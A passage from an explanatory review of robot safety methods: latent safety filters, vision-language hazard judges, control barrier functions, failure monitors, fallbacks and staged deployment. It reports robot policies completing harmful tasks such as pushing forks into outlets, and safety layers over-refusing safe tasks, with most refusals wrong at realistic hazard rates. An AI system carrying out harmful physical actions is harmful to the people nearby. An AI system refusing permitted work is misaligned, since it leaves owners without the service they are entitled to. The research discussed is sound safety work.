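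A world model can also fail to represent a hazard that is clearly visible in the camera images. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) placed a block in a simulated maze that a ball had to travel through. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The images showed the block, but the world model's latents for the two scenes were practically identical, and the safety filter failed to distinguish the scenes in every pair. A model that learns to predict its own next latent can do so quite well while ignoring a block that never moves.

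Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped, as the filter then distinguished 10% of the pairs. A separate small encoder, trained only on the safety labels, raised this to 86%. The researchers calibrated the original filter and the one with the separate encoder to let through about 2% of all dangerous pushes, and both did. But among pushes that were dangerous because of the block, the only obstacle whose position changed, the original filter let through 15% and the one with the separate encoder 3%. The filter with the separate encoder also rejected about half as many safe pushes as the original, and with it the ball reached its goal in 72% of runs instead of 39%. Mootz and colleagues tested this in one simulated maze with one world model.

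Objects that are missing from the training data are harder still. Nakamura and colleagues report that their filter kept working with sweet bags of other colours and with changed backgrounds, but a bag of another colour still spills in the same way. Jeon and colleagues suggest training video models on large collections of videos of people handling objects, but have not yet tried this. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify a new hazard with an image of the situation to avoid, and the filter treats every latent that is similar enough to the image's latent as a failure. The filter does not need retraining for each new hazard, but the latent must contain information about the hazard. In the maze, an image of the ball next to the block would not have helped, because the latent would have been almost the same without the block.

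## Foreseeing hazards with vision-language models

A robot can't learn that water ruins laptops from recordings that include no such spills. But people have often described this damage in manuals, warranty terms and online requests for help. Vision-language models train on this kind of material, so they might supply knowledge of consequences that are missing from robot data. Open X-Embodiment, one of the main collections of robot recordings, contains about one million demonstrations from 21 institutions, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026). That is large for a robot dataset, but very small compared with the web text, captions and pictures that vision-language models learn from.

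Roboticists call the use of such knowledge semantic safety. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes it as dealing with the countless "long-tail" common-sense constraints of places where people live and work. For example, an ordinary collision checker would allow a robot to carry a full cup over a laptop because the two don't touch, even though the cup could spill.

### From a picture to a refusal

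The simplest way to use this knowledge is to let a vision-language model check what a policy is about to do. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, put such a safety layer around robot policies without changing the policies themselves. It works in three steps:

1. The model receives the instruction, one camera image and a short label for the planned interaction, such as "insert" or "pour".
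2. It returns a risk score between 0 and 1, a decision to allow or refuse, and a brief reason.
3. If the decision is to allow, the policy's movement goes to the arm unchanged. If it is to refuse, the arm holds still and may open its gripper.

When the robot was about to push a metal utensil into a power strip, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B gave the movement a risk score of 1.0 and rejected it. For a movement with a harmless object near the same kind of outlet, it gave a score of 0.1 and allowed it.

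The model checks the scene at the start of the task and again about every 20 control steps, and the robot uses the latest answer in between. The robot acts on that answer before harm is imminent, because a sudden stop after that point can be unstable. Opening the gripper is a questionable default, since a robot holding a glass of water over a laptop would spill the water by letting go.

### The same movement in safe and unsafe scenes

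A robot that fails to push a fork into a socket may have recognised the danger, or it may just be clumsy. To distinguish the two, Chen and colleagues built *HazardArena*, released in April 2026, which uses pairs of scenes that require the same movement but differ in whether it does harm. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a hob in the other. *HazardArena* has 51 risk scenarios in seven categories, and the main tests used ten pairs covering all seven.

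The researchers trained four vision-language-action policies on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only. The table averages each policy's results over the ten pairs. The last column counts every run that reached the point of imminent harm, whether or not the robot finished the task.

| Policy | Completed the safe task | Completed the harmful task | Reached the point of imminent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
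| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π₀ | 36% | 33% | 61% |

All four policies completed the harmful tasks nearly as often as the safe ones, and they completed harmful tasks more often as training improved their skill. They are built on vision-language models, which probably contain the knowledge that putting a fork in a socket is dangerous. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on movements suppresses such knowledge or never connects it to the choice of action.

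Completed harm is a poor measure by itself, as the last column shows. In the outlet test, NORA finished the dangerous insertion slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%), but it got the object to the socket much more often (62% against 46%). NORA's completion rate was lower because it was worse at the last few centimetres, so a better gripper could raise it.

The researchers repeated the comparison on a real arm controlled by π₀, running 100 trials per instruction. They used an unpowered power strip and replaced the baby with a soft mannequin. The robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the harmful ones. It handed the mannequin a harmless object in 89% of trials and a dangerous one in 82%.

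The researchers generated refusal examples, in which the arm approaches the dangerous spot and then returns to its starting position, and trained on an equal mix of these and the safe demonstrations. On the real arm, completed harm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on the safe tasks stayed about the same. In simulation, π₀ still completed 4% of the harmful tasks, mostly where the safe and harmful versions looked and sounded alike. The policy may therefore have learned what refused scenes look like more than why they are dangerous. That would be a weakness in a new building, where a hazard may not resemble any of the examples.

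### What the safety layer caught

Chen and colleagues also tested the vision-language model's judgements on a set of scenes, half of them unsafe. They gave Qwen3-VL-32B the image and the text together, then each alone. The last column of the table is calculated for a robot that meets one hazardous scene in every 100.

| Input | Unsafe scenes refused | Safe scenes refused | Share of refusals that would be correct |
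|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 83.3% | 13.8% | about 6% |
| Text only | 91.6% | 25.0% | about 4% |
| Image only | 24.2% | 12.6% | about 2% |

The model caught more hazards without the image than with it. In these tests, the instruction often reveals the danger, as in "Place the phone onto the cooktop". The image mainly helped the model recognise harmless scenes, cutting wrong refusals from 25.0% to 13.8%. With the image alone, the model did only slightly better than refusing at random, but it could hardly be expected to do well without knowing what the robot had been told to do.

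This matters because many side effects can't be predicted from the wording of the task. For example, "Bring me the plate" doesn't mention the glass behind the plate. *HazardArena* mostly tests instructions that are themselves dangerous, so its 83.3% is weak evidence that the same model would notice a hazard while carrying out a harmless instruction.

The results also differ by type of hazard. The model caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but it also refused a third of the safe scenes in the fire category. It caught no property hazards. When the robot was about to throw away valuables, the model gave a risk score of 0.1 and allowed it. The prompt's question was whether the next step "could cause harm", and the model apparently didn't classify the loss of a ring as harm. The failure is in the judging step, and adding a line about property to the prompt might fix it, but only if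 someone notices the gap first.

### How many refusals would be right

Half of the test scenes were unsafe, so about 86% of the refusals with image and text were correct. Homes are much safer than that. Suppose that 1 scene in 100 is hazardous, which is an assumption and not a measurement. Out of 10,000 scenes, 100 are then hazardous, and the model refuses 83 of them. It also refuses 13.8% of the 9,900 safe scenes, which is 1,366. The share of correct refusals is

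83 / (83 + 1,366) ≈ 6%

At these rates, a household robot that does 50 tasks a day, with one check per task, would wrongly refuse about seven tasks a day, correctly refuse one every two or three days, and miss a hazard about every 12 days. An owner who sees that 16 out of 17 refusals are mistaken will probably start overriding them, including the correct ones. For half of the refusals to be correct, the model could wrongly refuse only about 0.8% of safe scenes.

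The real share of correct refusals may well be higher than 6%, because the safe scenes in the test are unusually hard. They are near copies of dangerous scenes, with harmless objects next to outlets and stoves. A real robot spends much of its day on simpler tasks, such as carrying cups to tables, and would probably refuse wrongly less often there, though how much less often is unknown. However, a lower rate of hazards would reduce the share. If 1 scene in 1,000 were hazardous and the error rates stayed the same, only about 0.6% of refusals would be correct.

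### Limits on movement instead of refusals

A robot doesn't need to refuse to carry water past a laptop if it can go around it. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns a language model's judgements into limits on where and how a robot arm may move. The system first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 images and labels each object in it. It then asks GPT-4o separate questions about whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above the laptop, whether the arm should be more careful near the laptop, and whether the cup may tilt.

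If the answer to the first question is yes, the software fits a smooth shape around the laptop and extends it upwards beyond the arm's reach. A function g(x) is below 1 when the gripper's position x is inside this shape and above 1 when it is outside. The margin is h = g(x) − 1, and the arm must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

which limits how fast the margin may shrink. Engineers call h a control barrier function. With α(h) = h², a margin of 0.4 may shrink by at most 0.16 per second. For a more cautious approach, the researchers used α(h) = h²/4, which lowers that to 0.04. At the edge of the forbidden region, h is zero and may not shrink at all, so the gripper can't enter.

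The filter runs 45 times a second, each time choosing the joint velocities closest to the commanded ones that respect all such limits, with an added penalty for tilting if the cup must stay upright. If an operator steers the cup straight at the laptop, the arm slows down and slides along the boundary it may not cross. The filter can run this fast because the language model has answered its questions before the arm moves.

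The researchers tested eight combinations of scene and held object, each with five movements that an operator steered remotely. In five of the combinations, the language model's limits went beyond ordinary collision avoidance. There, with a filter that prevented only collisions, the arm was breaking at least one limit 31% to 65% of the time. With the full filter, it broke none in any of the eight. This shows that the arm obeyed the limits it was given, but if GPT-4o had overlooked a hazard, crossing into it would not have counted as a violation.

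The filter also worked with trained policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped a robot arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. It didn't slow operators down in a small user study with a bottle, where they completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

On a test set of more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of the correct ones when asked about one pair of objects at a time, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. When asked for all the constraints at once, it found 78%, and 29% of its proposals were correct. These figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data. Still, a false alarm does much less harm here than in a system that refuses, because an unnecessary constraint usually only forces a detour, but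 in a crowded kitchen, enough unnecessary constraints could leave the arm no path.

New places cause two further problems. The system names each object by choosing the best fit from a fixed list of categories, so it may label an insulin pump as something sturdier, and GPT-4o then answers a question about the wrong object. The tests also used scenes where only the robot and the things it handled moved. Brunke and colleagues plan to add moving surroundings and constraints based on words such as "blocking". The robot on the Pittsburgh curb ramp lacked a constraint against blocking.

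### Naming a hazard and predicting it from an action

A robot choosing between movements has to predict how each one would change the danger, which is harder than identifying the danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks make it possible to compare the two abilities. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark, which drew on real scenes and hospital records of injuries. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) followed with ASIMOV-2.0, which tests the two abilities separately.

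In one of its 319 written scenarios, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model chooses the most likely injury from four options. It then reads about a possible action, telling the grandmother at once, and chooses whether this eliminates, reduces, increases or does not affect the risk. Finally, it answers a question about how severe the likely injury is after the action.

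GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right injury in 92.3% of cases on average, but the best scores were only 74% for predicting the effect of an action and 66% for predicting the severity afterwards. A model can name the injury by associating toddlers and pills with poisoning, but to predict what changes once the grandmother knows, it has to work out whether she can get the pill out in time.

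The second question is harder for a robot, because its actions are movements and not sentences. The judge in *HazardArena* receives the word "pour" but not the path of the arm, so it can't foresee that the robot's elbow will hit a vase. One possible solution is to show the judge a predicted video of the movement, but models also do worse on video than on text. Jindal and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks in short generated videos of accidents than in text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate.

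The models also had trouble relating a scene to the robot's own body. In 164 tests, they received a picture and a limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and had to point to objects that the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke the limit. The most common mistakes were about the shape and type of the gripper. These models are from September 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. More reasoning time already helped these models, and models that the researchers trained to reason about such limits did better than all the general models they tested.

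The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, concerns a model that directs a whole robot. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced it on 30 July 2026 without giving scores. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the benchmark covers four abilities:

- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- triggering a protective stop when a person comes too close or hardware fails
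- keeping the movement policy away from tasks that are infeasible or unlike its training
- asking a person when the instruction or the scene is unclear

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. This is closer to what a robot has to do in an unfamiliar place than answering a multiple-choice question about pills. But in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. The company evidently doesn't regard the model as a substitute for conventional safety equipment.

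### Hazards that arise during a household task

Many household accidents begin with a harmless request. A robot asked to heat soup may find a tea towel lying against the hob, and it should move the towel before turning on the heat. The household-task benchmark IS-Bench tests whether a model takes such a precaution before the risky step. The review *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that models often complete fewer tasks in this kind of test when they reason explicitly about safety. Extra caution can therefore interfere with the task even when the model itself, rather than a separate filter, decides what to do.

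Hazards are hard to foresee partly because they depend on timing. A running tap is harmless while the robot rinses a cup but becomes a hazard if the robot then leaves the room. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) therefore treats a hazard as a combination of the scene and the robot's next planned action. Its software stores safety rules that particular actions can trigger, so the rule about taps applies when the robot is about to walk away. The paper criticises earlier safeguards for refusing tasks when they could have removed the hazard.

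A model that plans the right precaution can still carry it out badly, such as by knocking over the soup while reaching for the towel. Newer benchmarks therefore measure what happens as the robot moves. *LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots, and tests six current models on it, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. OopsieVerse converts contact forces, temperature changes and spilled liquids into scores for mechanical, heat and water damage, so it would register a soaked phone. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* finds that such measurements of physical damage are still rare.

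### Slow answers, missed details and local rules

In *HazardArena*, Qwen3-VL-32B took 3.04 seconds on average to answer. In that time, an arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second travels 76 centimetres, and a child can reach into the scene. The smallest model the researchers timed still took 1.17 seconds. If the robot asks the model only occasionally, it doesn't have to wait at every step, but the scene may have changed since the last answer. Brunke and colleagues' approach avoids most of the delay by asking in advance, as long as the scene stays the same. To react to people who walk into the scene, a robot also needs a fast detector that doesn't wait for an explanation in words.

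Important details may also be out of view, such as whether a bottle is capped or a pan is hot. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the robot look from another angle, carry out a small test or ask a person. The paper notes that each of these takes time or effort and must itself be safe, since touching a pan to check whether it is stable could tip it over.

Over-refusal results partly from giving the model only two choices. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) adds others, such as asking a clarifying question or going ahead under a stated constraint. If something has already gone wrong, the robot can try to recover or call for human help. Under the assumptions above, the household robot's owner would get about seven unnecessary questions or detours a day instead of seven abandoned tasks. Many people would accept the detours, but probably not seven questions a day.

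Knowledge from the web also describes what is usual, but a particular building or hospital unit may have different rules. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, similarly objects that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

One response is to write the local rules into the model's instructions, for example that the robot must wait outside a room while a doctor is with a patient. This takes little work and no new training, but the model must then apply a written rule to what it sees. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, even the best model broke the rules it had been given in more than a third of cases.

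## Recognising an unfamiliar setting and choosing a response

A robot that can't predict the consequences of its next movement can still avoid harm if it detects this and does something harmless instead. Out-of-distribution detection compares the current situation with the training data. A runtime monitor makes this or a similar comparison while the robot works and raises an alarm when the resulting score passes a threshold.

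A high score means only that something is unusual. If the owners of a flat paint the hall green, every camera image from the hall may differ from the training data, even though the robot's predictions about cups and doors are as good as before. A low score is more dangerous when the robot's predictions are wrong. For example, a street where cars may turn right on a red light can look just like the streets in the training data, so the score stays low even though the robot's forecast of the traffic is wrong.

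### Distance from the training data

The simplest monitor stores feature vectors (lists of numbers that summarise a scene, such as a world model's latents) from normal operation and measures the distance from the current vector to the nearest stored one. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, did this with short text descriptions of what the robot's camera showed. To set the alarm threshold, they scored each normal scene against the other normal scenes and chose the value that 95% of the scores fell below. About 5% of normal scenes should then cause a false alarm.

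They tested this on simulated driving scenes based on known failures of self-driving cars, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best version caught 95% of the anomalies when given correct descriptions of the objects, and a version that compared camera images directly caught 86%. They then removed the routes where the anomalies appeared from its stored examples of normal driving. False alarms rose to 57% because harmless differences in scenery now counted as anomalies, which would make the system nearly useless in a new city.

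*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem with real robot arms. Its system, FAIL-Detect, learns from successful runs and gives high scores to observations or movements that would be unlikely in such a run. It flags a failure when the score at time t exceeds a threshold, μ(t) + h(t), where μ(t) is the average score of successful runs at that moment and h(t) is a margin. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues set the margin by conformal prediction to limit the share of successful runs that ever cross the threshold.

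Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gets 50%. FAIL-Detect reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever scoring method did best in each test.

The researchers then gave one robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula next to it, and another a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Some of the scoring methods flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones, when they used thresholds from the familiar setting. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new setting worked better, but someone has to collect those runs first. Some of the alarms may have been reasonable, since even the successful runs were often slow and jerky.

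Unfamiliar objects are hard to separate from familiar ones that the robot has misread. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) shows this for laser scans of streets. When its detector was set to find 95% of the unknown material, it also flagged 40% of the familiar material, sometimes including fences, poles and cyclists.

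### Disagreement among models

A robot can also check whether several networks agree, as Seo and colleagues' safety filter did. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes the usual method of training about five networks with the same design but different random starting values, then calculating the variance of their outputs. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to an obstacle. If their estimates are 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 metres, the variance is 0.004. If they are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 metres, the average is still 4, but the variance is 2 and the robot should slow down. Developers usually use familiar data to set the threshold for disagreement, as Seo and colleagues did. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one.

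This method misses errors that the networks share. *UfM* (2026) took networks that estimate distances from images and tested them on outdoor scenes so unfamiliar that almost every estimate was wrong. The calculated uncertainty stayed fairly low, because the networks' estimates can be within a metre of each other and all be wrong by tens of metres.

Networks can also agree because the danger isn't visible, as with the temperature of the wax in Kim and colleagues' pan. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) gives hidden vehicles as an example in traffic.

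As *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes from earlier research, long forecasts in some world models also drift towards situations that were common in training. The networks then agree more and more as the forecasts move further from reality.

### Prediction errors as events unfold

The robot can also wait and check its forecasts against what happens. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the start of an unfamiliar driving scene as a change in the stream of prediction errors. A standard way to find such a change is a cumulative sum:

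S(t) = max{0, S(t−1) + e(t) − μ − κ/2}

Here e(t) is the latest error, μ is the average error in familiar traffic, and κ is the smallest increase the designer wants to detect. Suppose μ is 0.3 metres, κ is 0.4 metres, and the alarm threshold is 1. Each error adds its excess over 0.5 metres to the sum, which can't fall below zero. Errors of 0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 metres give sums of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3, so the fifth error triggers the alarm. A single moderately bad forecast doesn't trigger it, and small errors bring the sum back towards zero.

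A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) therefore looks for the shortest delay that keeps false alarms below a fixed limit. Some delay is unavoidable, because a robot can't check a forecast of where a cyclist will be in three seconds until the three seconds have passed. Forecast errors also cover only what the robot forecasts, so a monitor of vehicle paths would have measured nothing about the passengers in the Tallinn bus.

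### Detectors trained on a policy's features

General-purpose robots often get new tasks and don't necessarily fail at them, so *SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on both successful and failed runs. The detector is a small network that learns to compute a failure score from the feature vectors a vision-language-action policy produces while choosing its movements. In one version, each time step adds between 0 and 1 to the score, so the effect of suspicious steps accumulates. The threshold for flagging a failure varies over time, as in FAIL-Detect, and is set using successful runs of familiar tasks.

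The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Averaged over the simulated tests, this version of SAFE had an AUROC of 81% on tasks from its training and 78% on new ones. The best distance-based method also reached 81% on training tasks but only 74% on new ones. Disagreement among ten sampled actions gave about 71% on both.

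SAFE's labels record only whether the robot completed its task, so training lowers the failure score even for a run in which the robot completed the task but broke a vase. FAIL-Detect has the same weakness if the successful runs it learns from include some that caused damage. Developers can label harm instead, as Nakamura and colleagues did when they trained their filter on images of spilled sweets, but they have to know which harms to label.

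Some designs use separate detectors for different kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which uses one method to detect erratic movement and a vision-language model to detect a robot that keeps moving without making progress. Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does, so combining them can increase the number of false alarms.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test on a real robot. Its monitor, MIND, splits the policy's feature vectors into simpler features with names such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". The failure score is a weighted sum of these features, so an operator can check which ones triggered the alarm. In simulation with the policy π₀.₅, MIND caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms,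 typically ten time steps after the failure began.

The best version of the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures on a real arm that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and it raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The operator usually stopped it about two seconds after things went wrong, so the alarm came at roughly the moment of failure. That may be early enough to stop the arm from continuing, but it is probably too late to keep a lid from slipping. When the robot stacked cups, the same version caught every failure with the second cup and none with the first. The evidence is thin, because there were few runs and the main version of the monitor was not clearly better than chance on the real robot.

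### Alarms that only measure time

In many tests, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until a time limit. A monitor can therefore get a good detection rate without using any sensors, just by raising an alarm when a run lasts longer than most successful runs do.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared such a clock with FIPER, a published failure monitor. The clock's balanced accuracy was at least as high as FIPER's on four of five tasks, including a pushing task where it reached 97%, compared with 71% for FIPER. In a separate test with another policy, changing only the rule for when runs end raised the clock's accuracy from 50% to 96.5%. However, the clock never did significantly better than FIPER on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the time of the alarm.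 MIND does fairly well on timing. In its simulated tests, it raised the alarm 10 to 28 steps after a failure began, compared with 49 to 158 for a timer.

### How many false alarms a robot can afford

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated whether acting on an alarm is better than ignoring it. In their simulations, an alarm makes the robot stop, reset the scene and start again, and they measured all costs in resets. One of their policies failed in 13.7% of runs. Stopping a failed run at its first step would save time worth 0.227 resets. A false alarm costs about 1.297 resets, because the robot has to reset and do the task again. The false-alarm rate at which the two balance is

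f = (0.137 / 0.863) × (0.227 / 1.297) ≈ 2.8%

In one study's two main conditions, false alarms were acceptable in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, even for a detector that caught every failure immediately. A detector modelled on SAFE was set to a 5% false-alarm rate but had a rate of 26.5% in the study's tests.

This calculation counts only the robot's time. If each failure also does damage worth one reset, and the alarm prevents that damage, the break-even rate rises to about 13%. A monitor that wastes a company's time can therefore still be worthwhile for the people around the robot, if the alarm comes before the damage and the response does no harm.

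The value of an alarm also depends on what the robot can do next. In 14 of 66 failures by one policy, there was a moment from which carrying on had at least a 50% chance of success. When the robot could also pause, let go of the object if necessary and pull back its arm, the number rose to 34. For deliberately weakened policies, fewer failures were recoverable with this manoeuvre than by carrying on.

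### Slowing down and retreating

A language model can assess whether an anomaly is dangerous, but this takes seconds. Sinha and colleagues therefore combined their fast alarm with this slower judgement. After an alarm, their drone keeps to paths from which it can still reach each of its emergency landing places until the language model's output arrives. This usually makes the drone slow down. In 500 simulated scenarios, it always reached the landing place the model selected, whereas a drone that began planning its escape only after the danger was identified succeeded in 15%.

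In a test on a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned. In a larger text-based test, the best model selected a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. The second stage thus distinguishes harmful anomalies from harmless ones, but it assesses only what the first stage flags, so it would not assess a familiar-looking street with a different traffic rule.

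FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does most of its slow work before an alarm. While everything is normal, it uses a vision-language model to find places a robot could retreat to, such as a flat roof for a drone. Another model lists types of danger, such as injury to a worker. FORTRESS then treats a place as unsafe if its description is much closer in meaning to one of these dangers than descriptions of ordinary safe places are.

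On the drone's hardware, finding retreats took about 6 seconds, and listing dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. In an emergency, the drone needed about 0.01 seconds to check for danger and 1.3 seconds to plan a path. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, FORTRESS flagged 82% of the dangerous descriptions and 2% of the safe ones. It could distinguish a ladder from a ladder with a person on it. Balanced accuracy depended heavily on the model used to compare meanings, at 90% with the best one and 73% and 66% with two others.

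FORTRESS assumes that the retreats stay fixed and that each danger covers a fixed radius. On a street, a robot may store an empty curb ramp as a retreat, and a wheelchair user may be on it a minute later.

### When stopping causes harm

An emergency stop is usually safe inside a factory fence because nobody else needs the space, but stopping on a street has side effects of its own. The robot on the Pittsburgh curb ramp and the Waymo cars that blocked junctions during the power cut were all standing still. In a kitchen, an arm that freezes while holding a pan over a flame lets the pan overheat.

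Choosing a fallback therefore also requires a prediction, and the robot has to make it when its predictions are least reliable. A company can make some of these choices in advance with people who know the area. Together they could mark wide stretches of pavement as waiting places, rule out waiting on ramps, in doorways and at fire exits, and require the robot to check that it can clear a crossing before entering it. The robot still has to respond to whoever is there, but it has fewer bad options.

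### Asking a remote person

A robot that can't decide can ask a person, as long as somebody is free to answer. Suppose 1,000 robots each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes two minutes. That is 2,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps about 33 operators busy on average. If each robot asks ten times an hour, the fleet keeps about 333 operators busy.

An unfamiliar district alone could cause such an increase. In Sinha and colleagues' test with camera images, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57%. If every request came from a false alarm, a similar rise would increase requests from one an hour to about 11.

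These averages assume that the requests are spread out. To keep waits short when requests arrive at random, the company needs more than 33 operators, perhaps 45. But if a power cut makes all 1,000 robots send requests at once, 45 operators can answer 45 requests every two minutes, and the last robot waits about 44 minutes. Every robot therefore needs a safe way to wait for an answer. The answer can also be wrong, as when a remote worker told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

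### Widening the operational design domain

Before a company sends robots into a new district, it can look for situations in which they would cause harm. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs even though no part is broken, for example because a sensor or algorithm has limits. It divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to make the known unsafe scenarios safer and search for the unknown ones. For example, an illuminated advertisement behind a traffic light is an unknown unsafe scenario until somebody thinks of it, a test reveals it, or it contributes to a crash.

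For a delivery robot, the process could look like this:

1. Engineers and local people list possible hazards, including harm to people who never deal with the robot. Wheelchair users, for example, can point out which ramps they depend on.
2. Staff map the pavements, crossings, signals and waiting places, and record the local traffic rules.
3. Robots drive with a supervisor beside them, at the hours and in the weather that the company plans to allow. The company also simulates what would have happened if the supervisor had not intervened.
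4. A few robots work without a supervisor on limited routes, and the company adds robots, hours and streets only if the results stay good.
5. The company decides in advance which events will make it withdraw from a street, a type of weather or the whole district.

Waymo's published approach to new cities is similar. People first drive its cars to map the streets, and then the software drives with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Waymo compares the results with its performance in cities where it already operates, and adapts the system to local differences. It then usually carries employees without a specialist in the car before opening the service to the public.

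Even a faultless trial is weak evidence about rare events. If an event does not occur in n independent attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. If supervised robots make 100,000 crossings without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as one in 33,000. At Starship's average of about 37 crossings per robot per day, a fleet of 1,000 robots makes 37,000 crossings a day, so it could have about one serious incident every day.

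Trials also differ from normal service. A trial in June doesn't include dark evenings at rush hour, and ten robots can't produce the crowding or the burst of requests that a thousand can. A supervisor on the pavement may move the robot before it blocks anyone, and passers-by may behave differently when the supervisor is there.

Staged release has to continue after launch, partly because a software update can change how robots behave on streets where they have already passed trials, as happened when Waymo's cars began moving off too early near school buses. A company that can exclude one junction, or all driving after dark, within minutes can limit the harm while it looks for the cause. But it needs reports from third parties to know when to do so, because a blocked ramp may never appear in the robot's own data.

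## What carries over from training environments and what does not

Robots now learn household tasks in around a hundred homes. The recordings from all of them show whether the task succeeded, but seldom what else changed. A side effect that never appears in a robot's data, such as a blocked ramp, can't influence its training. A robot can therefore keep getting better at its task in new places without getting better at foreseeing the harm it does there.

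### What the robot learns to copy

Most vision-language-action policies learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task, and training adjusts the policy until it gives a high probability to the movements they made. The survey of these policies' safety by Li and colleagues gives the quantity that training minimises:

L(θ) = −E[Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l)]

Here π_θ is the policy with adjustable numbers θ, aₜ is the demonstrator's action at step t, o≤ₜ is the robot's observations so far, and l is the instruction. E averages over the recorded demonstrations. In a simplified case with a few possible movements, giving the demonstrated movement a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss at that step, and giving it 0.6 adds about 0.5. The loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to a harmless swerve or to a movement that hits a glass.

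Robots trained by imitation still learn some care, because demonstrators steer around glasses. But a recording contains only the detour, not the reason for it. A policy trained in one kitchen may learn only to swing left at a particular counter, whereas "go around glasses" becomes the simpler pattern when the training data covers a hundred kitchens with glasses in different places. This is a good reason to hope that training in more homes will help, as long as the demonstrators didn't clear the glasses away before recording.

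### Task success in unfamiliar homes

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence studied how much training in more homes helps a robot with the task itself. They trained versions of their π₀.₅ policy on mobile-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. The robot put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and made a bed. Every version trained on the same number of distinct samples, so the versions with more locations didn't have more data.

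Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test homes themselves, so an unfamiliar home was hardly a disadvantage on these four tasks. A version trained only on the mobile robots' recordings from those 104 locations, without data from other robots or the web, did significantly worse. The final policy also worked in three real homes, on tasks that took two to five minutes.

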